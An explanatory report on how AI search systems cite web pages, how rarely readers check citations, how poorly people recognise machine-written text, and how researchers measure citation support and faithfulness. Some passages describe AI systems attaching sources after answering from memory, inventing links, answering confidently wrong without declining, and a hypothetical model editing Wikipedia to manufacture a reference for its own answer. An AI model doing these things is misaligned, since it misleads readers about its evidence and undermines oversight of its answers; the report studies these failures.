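# Checking the sources of AI answers when the sources may be machine written

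## What does checking a citation establish?

An AI search system is a language model that searches the web and answers questions in prose, with links to the pages it cites. Examples are ChatGPT with search, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, Microsoft's Copilot, and Perplexity. Readers can open the links and compare the sources with the answer. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* recommends opening a cited source, checking that it supports the answer, looking at its date, and using an authoritative source when accuracy matters. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* recommends clicking the supporting links and checking important information in more than one place.

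A citation check means opening a cited source to see whether it supports the claim attached to it. The check assumes that the source is evidence independent of the model that gave the answer, which hardly needed saying when people wrote nearly all web pages. Language models now write web pages too, so another model, or even the same one, may have written the cited page. How much that matters depends on what a citation check can establish.

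### From question to linked answer

A language model working alone answers from patterns that training left in its numerical parameters, which contain no passage a reader could look up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and puts them into the model's input, and the model answers from them. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a model's learned patterns with a store of documents in this way. Their models produced more specific and more factual text than a comparable model without retrieval. They also listed provenance, showing where an output came from, among the problems still open.

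AI search applies the method to the open web. The model first turns the question into its own search queries, which Google calls query fan-out in its guide for website owners. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, and ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after getting the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". A search engine returns a list of pages for each query. A ranking step orders them and keeps some, their text goes into the model's input, and the model generates an answer with links. "Deep research" agents, which produce long reports, repeat this loop many times. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research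 Agent* (2026) describes one such design, in which a separate reranking model picks a subset of the results after every search, and the agent uses that subset to decide whether to search again.

Readers normally see none of this. To observe part of it, Chen and Koudas (2026, *What Drives AI Citations?*) sent 651 questions about US home internet service to the models through their programming interfaces and logged the searches. ChatGPT's model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages its own search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Order alone accounts for some of that gap. When Chen and Koudas rotated the same eight sources through every position, the model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. They tested a small model on consumer questions, so the exact figures may not carry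 over to larger models or to medicine.

A traditional search engine shows nine or ten links, each with its publisher's name and a snippet. The reader chooses among them and can often see when two pages disagree. An AI search system chooses the sources before the reader sees anything. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and found that a GPT model with web search cited a median of three sources. The model's hundred most-cited websites overlapped by only 25% with those on Google's ordinary results pages. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer than in the same model's answers from memory. They were 60% rarer in Google's AI Overviews, but AI Overviews run on a different model, so that figure combines the effect of web search with the difference between models.

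A reader also can't assume that a cited page would have ranked well in an ordinary search. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT's model retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for every query behind the answer, although about half came from websites that did appear there. The cited pages also overlapped by 15% between two runs of the same question on the same day, so checking the links under one answer reveals little about the links the next person will get.

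### Citations as a tool for oversight

Developers added citations to these systems partly to solve a problem in training. They improve language models by having people rate the models' answers, and a rater who knows nothing about a subject cannot tell a correct paragraph from a fluent mistake. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI addressed this by training GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model issued one command at a time to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The software stored each quotation with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the collected quotations, and used the quotations to write its answer.

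Human raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team used their ratings to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The quotations let raters judge accuracy "without engaging in a difficult and subjective process of independent research". Even so, a comparison took around ten minutes on average, and the raters were paid, trained and mostly university-educated.

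*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that lets readers check a claim against a quotation instead of a whole source. The model follows each claim with a quotation, and DeepMind constrained its output so that the quotation had to match the source word for word. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Answers met both standards 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a set that called for explanations. When the system declined the roughly 30% of questions on which its answers scored worst, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

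Raters in both projects could not judge whether an answer was true, so they were asked whether the quoted passage supported it. Both teams acknowledged the limits of this substitution. Nakano and colleagues called references "far from a panacea", because their training rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, whether or not those references reflect the evidence fairly. Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth on TruthfulQA, an adversarial set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers to be plausible and supported, but only 22.2% to be truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink's slogan, which shows that a source can fully support a false claim. The gap is presumably smaller on everyday questions.

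WebGPT's raters also scored how trustworthy each source was, and they were told to count a claim as supported only if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. GopherCite's raters judged the quotation and the page title, and the system passed along whatever Google Search returned. A reader who clicks a link and stops after finding the sentence has made the same check as GopherCite's raters, and still has to judge whether the source is reliable.

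### Four properties of a sound citation

A citation can be sound in four respects: the page exists, the page supports the claim, the answer came from the page, and the page is good evidence.

A reader can confirm that a cited page exists by clicking the link. Models answering from memory can make up references that look real, but a search system links to pages it has fetched. In the test by Chen and Koudas, all 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT's model cited were among those its searches had returned. A link in an AI search answer will therefore almost always work, and a reader learns very little by confirming that it does.

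Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a reference to an address that the platform itself identifies as supporting the response, so the link is the platform's assertion and can be wrong. Because support is a relation between two texts, someone with no knowledge of the subject can usually judge it. This made it very useful for training, but it also means that support cannot establish whether the claim is true.

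It is harder to find out whether the answer came from the page, because a model can produce a claim from memory and then attach a page that happens to agree with it. This is called a post-rationalised citation. Comparing the two texts can't reveal it, because they look exactly as they would if the model had taken the claim from the page. Someone has to remove or alter the page and run the question again. GopherCite generated its answer before its quotation, and Menick and colleagues wrote that their method made no attempt to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the claim. Current models also use memory in their answers. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT's model mentioned a brand that the question had not named, Chen and Koudas found no cited page that named it either.

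Researchers call a citation faithful if the page supports the claim and also influenced the model in making it. Faithfulness matters a great deal to anyone assessing the system, but less to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true. A good page is good evidence even if the model found it after writing the answer. If the answer did come from the page, the agreement between them adds no further evidence, because the model has only repeated what it was given, and the reader still has only the page to support the claim.

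A page is good evidence for a claim if it would have been less likely to contain that claim had the claim been false. This depends mostly on things that are not on the page, such as who produced it, how they knew, and whether anyone checked. Companies try to handle the problem through ranking. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says the company designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, but acknowledges that there may not be much high-quality material for uncommon searches. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues described a worse case, in which a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. They thought the risk from WebGPT was very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links.

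### An invented example

Suppose a shop sells capsules of velmora root, a plant that does not exist. The owner gives a language model only the product's name and asks for an article on its health benefits. The article includes the sentence "In a 12-week trial, 600 mg a day lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 points." Nobody ran such a trial. The model generated the sentence because articles about supplements tend to contain one like it. The owner publishes the article without reading it.

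A month later, someone asks an AI search system whether velmora root lowers blood pressure. The system retrieves the shop's article and answers, with a link, that 600 mg a day lowered systolic pressure by 8 points in a 12-week trial. The reader carefully checks the link and finds a sentence with the same dose, duration and result. Without the article, the system would have had no figure to give, because its model's training data contained nothing about velmora root. So the page exists, supports the claim, and is where the claim came from. But the reader still has no reason to think the root affects blood pressure, because nobody measured the result the page reports. Looking for the trial and failing to find it would expose the problem, but that means searching for a second source, which goes beyond checking the link.

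The citation to the shop's article fails because the article's claim did not come from any fact about the world. It would fail in the same respect if the owner had paid a copywriter who made up the trial. Suppose instead that the root and the trial were real, and that a hospital pharmacist gave a language model the trial report, had it write a leaflet, and checked every figure against the report. A citation to that leaflet could be sound in all four respects, even though a model wrote every word. Language models do make pages like the shop's very quick and easy to produce, whereas a detailed, fluent article used to be at least a weak sign that somebody had spent time on the subject.

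### Degrees of machine authorship

A page is machine-written if a language model produced all or most of its text. Many other pages are written with some help from a model, and when checking a citation to one of them, it helps to know whether the model supplied the claims or only the wording.

When a model generates a whole text, both the words and the claims usually come from the model, unless the prompt supplied the facts, as the pharmacist's did. Edited text is harder to classify, because the finished page can look the same whether a journalist corrected a model's draft or a model restructured a journalist's draft. In the first case, the claims began with the model and a person has vetted some of them. In the second, the claims are the journalist's except where the rewriting changed them. Translation separates words from claims most clearly. If a model translates a Finnish health agency's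 advice into English, the words are the model's and the claims are the agency's, barring mistakes in translation. Such a page technically meets the definition above, but it has little in common with the velmora article.

The mildest case is text that a person wrote and AI polished. Huang and colleagues say they used tools such as Grammarly and ChatGPT to improve the grammar and readability of parts of *Answer Bubbles*, and AI coding tools for part of their software, but that the scientific content is their own. It would be odd to trust their measurements less because of the grammar checking. Google's rules for website owners allow pages made with the help of generative AI if they meet its general search standards and spam policies, so a page's appearance in Google's results doesn't show that a person wrote it.

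Machine-written answers can be accurate. In 2021, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Although preference is a looser standard than truth, accuracy was one of the raters' criteria, and Nakano and colleagues judged WebGPT about as accurate as the people on those questions. But when asked whether a wish made while dreaming will succeed, WebGPT cited a source for its answer that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

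## Do readers check citations, and can they recognise a machine-written page?

A citation protects readers only if they use it. They may never open the cited page, open it without reading it, or read it without realising that a language model wrote it. Researchers have fairly good data on how rarely people open sources and how poorly most people recognise machine-written text, but they know much less about what people do with a page once they open it.

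### How often people open sources

The best record of ordinary searching is the Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which studied a month of web browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The software logged 91,121 visits to Google results pages in March 2025. In April the researchers collected the results page for each search, saved up to three of the sources in any AI Overview, and compared them with the page each person had visited next. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages, or roughly 150 times across the whole panel in a month. They also clicked ordinary results less often when there was an AI Overview (8% of visits against 15%) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%).

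The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. It leaves out sources that appear only after a reader presses "Show all", and on a phone Google may show no sources until the reader asks for more. The researchers also collected the results pages between ten days and six weeks after the searches, so some people will have seen and clicked sources that were gone by then. But even if the true rate were several times higher, it would still be small. The difference in ordinary clicks is harder to interpret, because Google shows AI Overviews more often for longer queries and for questions, and people may click less after those anyway. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the form of the query and each person's habits, but browsing records can't establish the cause, as they note.

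People sometimes have good reason not to click on sources. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to read them, and the Pew click rate averages such searches with questions about medicines and money. It would be more worrying if people ignored the sources when their task was to decide whether an answer was right.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) describes a study in which twelve undergraduates put questions to nine AI systems, such as whether renewable energy or carbon capture does more against climate change, and judged the accuracy of each answer. The researchers gave them no instructions about references. Although the students were assessing accuracy, they hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12%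 for clicking. Satisfaction still averaged above 4 out of 5 on most systems, and it was high even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had scored lowest for accuracy. Twelve students are far too few to rank nine systems, and mouse movements are an imperfect measure of attention.

People describe their own habits differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly in May 2025 for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). They found that 94.7% reported checking answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. This can be consistent with the Pew data, since someone who checks one answer in fifty is part of the 94.7% but adds very little to a click rate. The survey also suggests that counting clicks on citations misses some of the checking, because respondents' most common methods included looking up more information online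 and seeing what other people had written about the topic, as well as reviewing the chatbot's sources.

### What a link does for readers who don't open it

A link can change how readers see an answer even if they don't open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type in ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered each question in no more than three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. One group saw citations relevant to the answer, while another saw citations taken at random from other participants' questions.

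Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The software found the relevant citations by searching Google for pages that matched an answer GPT-4 had already written, so participants were giving credit for research that had played no part in the answer. One of the eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed described the same impression, saying of a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

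Ding and colleagues also recorded who checked citations, which in their experiment meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did it at least once. Those who checked trusted the answers less. Where someone had checked a random citation, trust averaged 7.55, which was not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Because participants chose when to check, this doesn't show that seeing the address cancelled the effect of an irrelevant link. Those who already doubted an answer may have been the ones who looked. Seeing the address also wouldn't help readers with the velmora root page, because its address would look relevant.

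*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers preregistered it, which means they published their plan before collecting data, and used a sample representative of the US population. On average, people trusted AI search less than traditional search, but links and citations raised their trust in it, even when the links were wrong or invented.

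Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people found much weaker effects. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plants, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with source icons, one of several statements of the system's confidence, both, or neither. The source icons produced slightly more trust than a percentage score for confidence, but trust often didn't differ from that in the group that saw no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between indicators disappeared. Participants couldn't click on anything and didn't have to act on the advice, which may explain some of the disagreement with the other two experiments. On balance, links probably raise trust before a reader knows whether an answer is right, but how much they raise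 it in everyday use is unclear.

In the same experiment, people rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, and correct answers averaged 3.78 while wrong ones averaged 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day, and a daily drug dose of up to 7,400 mg where the correct version had a maximum of 2,400 mg. If people can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones by reading them, they can't limit their checking to the wrong ones.

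### Who decides to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people who could look up anything they liked. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer that included working links. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, and participants earned a small bonus for each question they answered. A button opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

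Most participants did the same thing for all six questions. For every question, 82 opened web pages other than AI tools, while 63 never did. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they looked. Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor, and people with more trust were much less likely to visit other pages. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterwards, so catching the chatbot in a mistake may have lowered it for some of the people who checked.

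Participants rarely used citations for this checking. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened came from the chatbot's links. They nearly always started their own search, which the button next to the chatbot made easy. A fresh search is arguably the better habit, because it can turn up pages that disagree, but even people who check everything this way may never look at the cited source.

Opening web pages did not make participants more accurate, however. This was partly because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. One asked which non-primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages credit Asian elephants, which passed a similar test in 2006. When the chatbot answered "elephants", a participant who searched could easily find a page that gave the same answer. Yazan and colleagues think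 that many people treated one such match as confirmation. People who consulted a second AI tool scored higher overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted it more than usual, so their higher scores may be due to differences between the people rather than to the tool.

These participants were paid, knew that software was recording their browsing, and had agreed to install it, although most people who reached that step gave up. They therefore probably checked far more than the public does, and their behaviour is better evidence of how people check sources than of how often they do.

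### After the click

None of these records shows whether anyone read the page. Pew's software logged addresses, and the browser extension logged which tab was active. Timing allows a rough estimate of how much people could have read. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues took about 20 minutes on average to complete the whole survey, including a tutorial and several questionnaires. That left at most about three minutes per question to read the chatbot's answer, search, open pages and choose an option, which is enough time to find a matching sentence but not to read a long article and look into who published it.

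Paid readers don't always read carefully either. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) mentions earlier work in which crowdworkers spent only seconds on long texts before evaluating them. WebGPT's trained raters, by contrast, spent ten minutes on each comparison. Ordinary readers presumably fall somewhere in between, but there seems to be no good measurement of how long they stay on a cited page or what they look for there. This gap matters because a reader can use the browser's search box to confirm that a page supports a claim, but has to read the rest of the page to notice that it has no author, method or original source.

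### Recognising machine-written text

Most people who open the page and read it carefully still won't be able to tell whether a language model wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Only two of the 24 separate accuracy estimates for text were clearly better than chance. Accuracy averaged 58% across studies of personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts, where the judges included surgeons, admissions staff and university lecturers. In several of these studies, the evaluators also thought the machine-written documents were better.

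The count of two in 24 slightly understates people's ability. Many of the studies had fewer than ten judges, and Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges rather than the number of texts they read. As a result, two raters who caught 97% and 99% of machine-written application statements don't count as clearly above chance. The review is sound on the average reader, but its method can't rule out that some people are very good at recognising machine-written text.

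One of the two clear successes bears directly on citations. In a study of 21 women who exchanged messages with either a person or a chatbot, those who knew in advance that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. The sample is very small, and the study tested conversations rather than web pages. But almost every experiment on recognition tells people to look for machine writing, whereas someone who clicks a citation is usually looking for a fact, so the experiments may well overstate how often ordinary readers recognise machine writing.

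*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a much bigger test, in which 1,054 people judged short news texts by six models and could not tell them from human writing. The result deserves less weight than the test's size suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, leaving very few human ones for comparison, and the models were old (the newest was GPT-4o). The reported totals also conflict, because 1,054 people judging at least five texts each would have made over 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

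*Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which may draw on some of the same data, adds a distinction between true and false texts. Participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of machine-written fake items but only 44.6% of machine-written legitimate ones. If that holds, the machine-written pages that readers notice will tend to be the ones that already look wrong. But people who call anything dubious "machine-written" would produce the same pattern without recognising machine writing.

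People who often use language models for writing are much better at recognising machine-written articles. Russell and colleagues hired nine people to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the readers never used language models or did not use them for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used models to write or edit, flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and 4% of the human ones, with no training or feedback.

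A page flagged by a reader from the experienced group is much more likely to be machine-written than one flagged by a reader from the inexperienced group. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 cited pages are machine-written. An inexperienced reader would flag about 113 of those, along with 414 of the 800 human pages, so a flagged page would have a 22% chance of being machine-written, close to the 20% chance for a page picked at random. An experienced reader would flag about 185 of the machine-written pages and 32 of the human ones, so a flagged page would have an 85% chance of being machine-written.

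The experienced readers then judged four more sets of articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some by OpenAI's o1-pro, and some that a model had reworked to hide its style. The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. They relied heavily on words that models use often, such as "crucial" and "testament", but also on tidy structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers took any unusual word or a neutral tone as a sign of machine writing. They also expected models to make more grammatical errors than people, but models make fewer.

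Individual experts were less dependable than the vote. One caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude but only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro, and none of the 30 that o1-pro had written in a disguised style. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Any skill that depends on the writing patterns of particular models can go out of date. o1-pro dates from late 2024, and there is little evidence on how well experienced readers detect text from the models of 2026.

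Teaching the skill is also hard. According to the research summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), training raised people's accuracy only to about 55% in tests with GPT-3. People who use the models daily seem to learn something that a short lesson doesn't teach. Readers could instead give the page to a language model, but they would first have to suspect it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) shows that the strongest models now match trained AI-text detectors, and one of them costs under three cents a page.

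### Can a few checkers protect everyone else?

Most readers may not need to check citations if a few careful readers find bad sources and warn everyone else, or prompt the AI company to stop citing them. Most restaurant diners similarly rely on inspectors and other diners' complaints instead of inspecting the kitchen themselves. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether this works for AI search, but the studies above bear on parts of it.

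Some readers are careful, such as the 82 people who looked up every question. The experienced annotators show that a handful of people can identify machine-written articles almost perfectly by voting, but this requires several people to read the same article. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 an article, or roughly $15 to $30 an hour, which implies that each reader spent four to eight minutes per article. Volunteers would have to spend that time on pages they had no prior reason to doubt.

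The people who can recognise machine writing may also not be the ones who check sources. Russell and colleagues found that frequent users of language models could recognise it. In Yazan and colleagues' sample, people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more, and people with more trust opened fewer outside pages. Together, these findings raise the possibility that the readers best able to recognise machine writing are among the least likely to check, but they are only suggestive because the two studies measured different kinds of use in different groups.

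Warnings then have to reach other readers, as they already do with books. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines Amazon reviews in which customers say they suspect that a model wrote the book they bought. Other customers can read these reviews before buying. Whether the reviewers are right is an open question, and if many of them are like the inexperienced annotators, they will wrongly accuse a lot of human authors. AI search answers generally have no public reviews. A reader can complain to the company, but the next person to ask the question won't see the complaint.

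The next person may not see the same source either, because citations change from one run of a question to the next. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Ronald Sielinski found that they changed even between runs ten minutes apart. A warning about one page therefore protects only readers whose answers cite it, unless the company acts on the warning for everyone.

The same data offer the idea some support, because a few websites received a large share of the citations while many others appeared rarely. A few dozen diligent people could plausibly monitor the most-cited sites on a popular subject, which would cover a large share of the citations that others see. They would be much less likely to come across a rarely cited site, such as the shop that sells velmora root.

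## Do cited pages support the answer, and did the answer come from them?

Few readers open citations, but researchers have checked a great many of them, by hand and with software. Most of these studies measure support, or whether the cited page backs up the answer. A smaller and newer group of experiments measures faithfulness, or whether the page also influenced the answer. A system can do well on support and badly on faithfulness, and the two need very different tests.

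### Defining support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition of support, which it calls attribution to identified sources. A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary listener would agree with a sentence that begins "According to this source" and ends with the statement.

In the main example, a system states that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and cites a Wikipedia paragraph. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but a listener can work it out from his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release in November 1968, so the statement passes. Some cases also need knowledge from outside the source. A source that lists three films with running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only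 for a listener who knows that those films make up the trilogy.

A listener also has to understand a statement before checking it against a source. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the listener works out from the conversation who "he" is and what time the statement refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators judge first whether they understood a statement, and only then whether the source supported it.

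The definition doesn't require the source to be correct. Rashkin and colleagues assume that the source is a reference work and leave its quality to other measures. A citation to the velmora root article would pass, and a system that accurately cites false pages will score well on any test built on this definition.

### Scoring a three-sentence answer

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so Gao, Yen and colleagues replaced them with software in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). Their benchmark, ALCE, uses an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. In the formulas below, φ(passage, sentence) is 1 if the classifier predicts that the passage implies the sentence, and 0 otherwise. ALCE splits an answer into sentences and gives the answer two scores.

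Citation recall is the share of sentences that the cited passages fully support. For a sentence *s* with a set of cited passages *C*:

- recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

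- *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.
- precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose a system writes three sentences about an invented lighthouse and cites four passages, A to D.

| Sentence | What the cited passages say | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871. | A: It opened in 1871. B: Seabirds nest near it. | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
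| It is 31 metres tall and its beam reaches 20 miles. | C: It is 31 metres tall. D: Its beam reaches 20 miles. | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| Its last keeper left in 1988. | A: The last keeper left in 1986. | 0 | A: 0 |

Passage A supports the first sentence on its own, so B is irrelevant. C and D each support a different half of the second sentence, so both count. The third sentence contradicts its source. Two of the three sentences are supported, so recall is 67%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

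A sentence with no citation scores 0 for recall even if it is true. This matters because some systems often answer without searching. *Sources of Truth*, a 2026 audit of mental health questions, found that gpt-5.4-mini searched the web in only 50.3% of 380 requests and gave substantial answers without citations in the rest. Checking only the citations a system gives will miss those answers.

Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's verdicts agreed with those of human judges 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. A system could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it, so ALCE scores fluency and correctness separately.

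One of their comparisons also bears on faithfulness. On a set of factual questions, the version of ChatGPT available in 2023 had a citation recall of 73.6% when it answered from five passages. When it answered from memory and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, recall fell to 26.7%, although the answers were almost as accurate. Citing after the fact was easy to notice there because the attached passages often failed to support the answer. But a model that has the passages while it writes can answer from memory and cite ones that match, and then support scores don't show where the answer came from.

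### The first audits of commercial systems

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 people judge answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The 1,450 questions ranged from old Google searches to Oxford entrance essay topics. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers the judges found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspected that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant to the question.

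Two years later, the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited an address that led to an error page. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and never declined to answer.

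The Tow Center gave the tools a passage and asked where it came from, whereas a search system normally finds a page first and then writes about it. The task was fair, since the researchers chose excerpts whose source appeared in Google's first three results, but each tool had only one attempt at each excerpt. The test also didn't measure whether a page cited in an ordinary answer supports that answer, though news coverage made it sound as if it did. In *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, Nolan (2025) told *Fortune*'s readers that the tools were wrong over 60% of the time "when citing news".

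Both audits are too old for their percentages to be used to describe the systems of late 2026. Liu and colleagues collected answers in February and March 2023, and the Tow Center ran its queries in February 2025.

### Links to pages that never existed

A cited page can't support an answer if it doesn't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten commercial models and agents, all with web search. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had ever saved the page, and as invented if it hadn't. By this measure, between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were invented, and between 5.4% and 18.5% were either stale or invented.

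The archive doesn't hold every page, so some of the links counted as invented will have led to real pages that disappeared before anyone saved them. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but this error pushes the figures up. The differences between systems are probably more reliable than the exact rates. None of the failed links from four OpenAI search models were stale, which suggests that the models were making addresses up, while about 65% of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent led to pages that had once existed.

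Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary search models. That difference depends heavily on Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and Koudas, who found that ChatGPT's model cited only addresses its searches had returned. This is probably because systems make links in different ways. Software can copy an address straight from the search results, or the model can write the address itself and may get it wrong. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used a much larger record of real conversations and found that about 5% of the 168,510 links ChatGPT cited were not among the logged search results, a figure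 between the two earlier results. The model didn't necessarily invent these links, since it may have reached some of them by following links from other pages. A link in a ChatGPT answer will very probably work, but the same may not be true of every product.

Invented links are fairly easy to correct, because software can test them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that reports whether an address works and whether a web archive has a copy, and let them revise their answers to 435 expert-written questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure for GPT-5.1 is too low, because the paper's own breakdown of the final answers lists 0.6% of that model's links as dead and another 1.8% as likely invented. The total of 2.4% is still a large improvement on 16.0%.

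The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visits. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or just blocked. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, benefited much less from the tool. It called the tool but kept producing addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

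The experiment recorded whether the final links worked, but not whether the new pages supported the claims. Gemini tested its links in a separate step after writing its answer, so if it replaced a dead link with a live one at that point, the original claim can't have come from the new page. Correcting links this way could easily turn invented citations into post-rationalised ones.

### Can software judge support?

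Recent counts of support use much larger samples than the one by Liu and colleagues. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, reports a count by Xu and colleagues that classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. This isn't directly comparable with the 2023 finding that nearly half of sentences lacked full support, because Xu and colleagues counted single claims, and a sentence can contain several. If each sentence made three claims and each claim had an independent 11% chance of failing, about 30% of sentences would lack full support. Support has probably improved since 2023, but we can't tell how much from these two figures.

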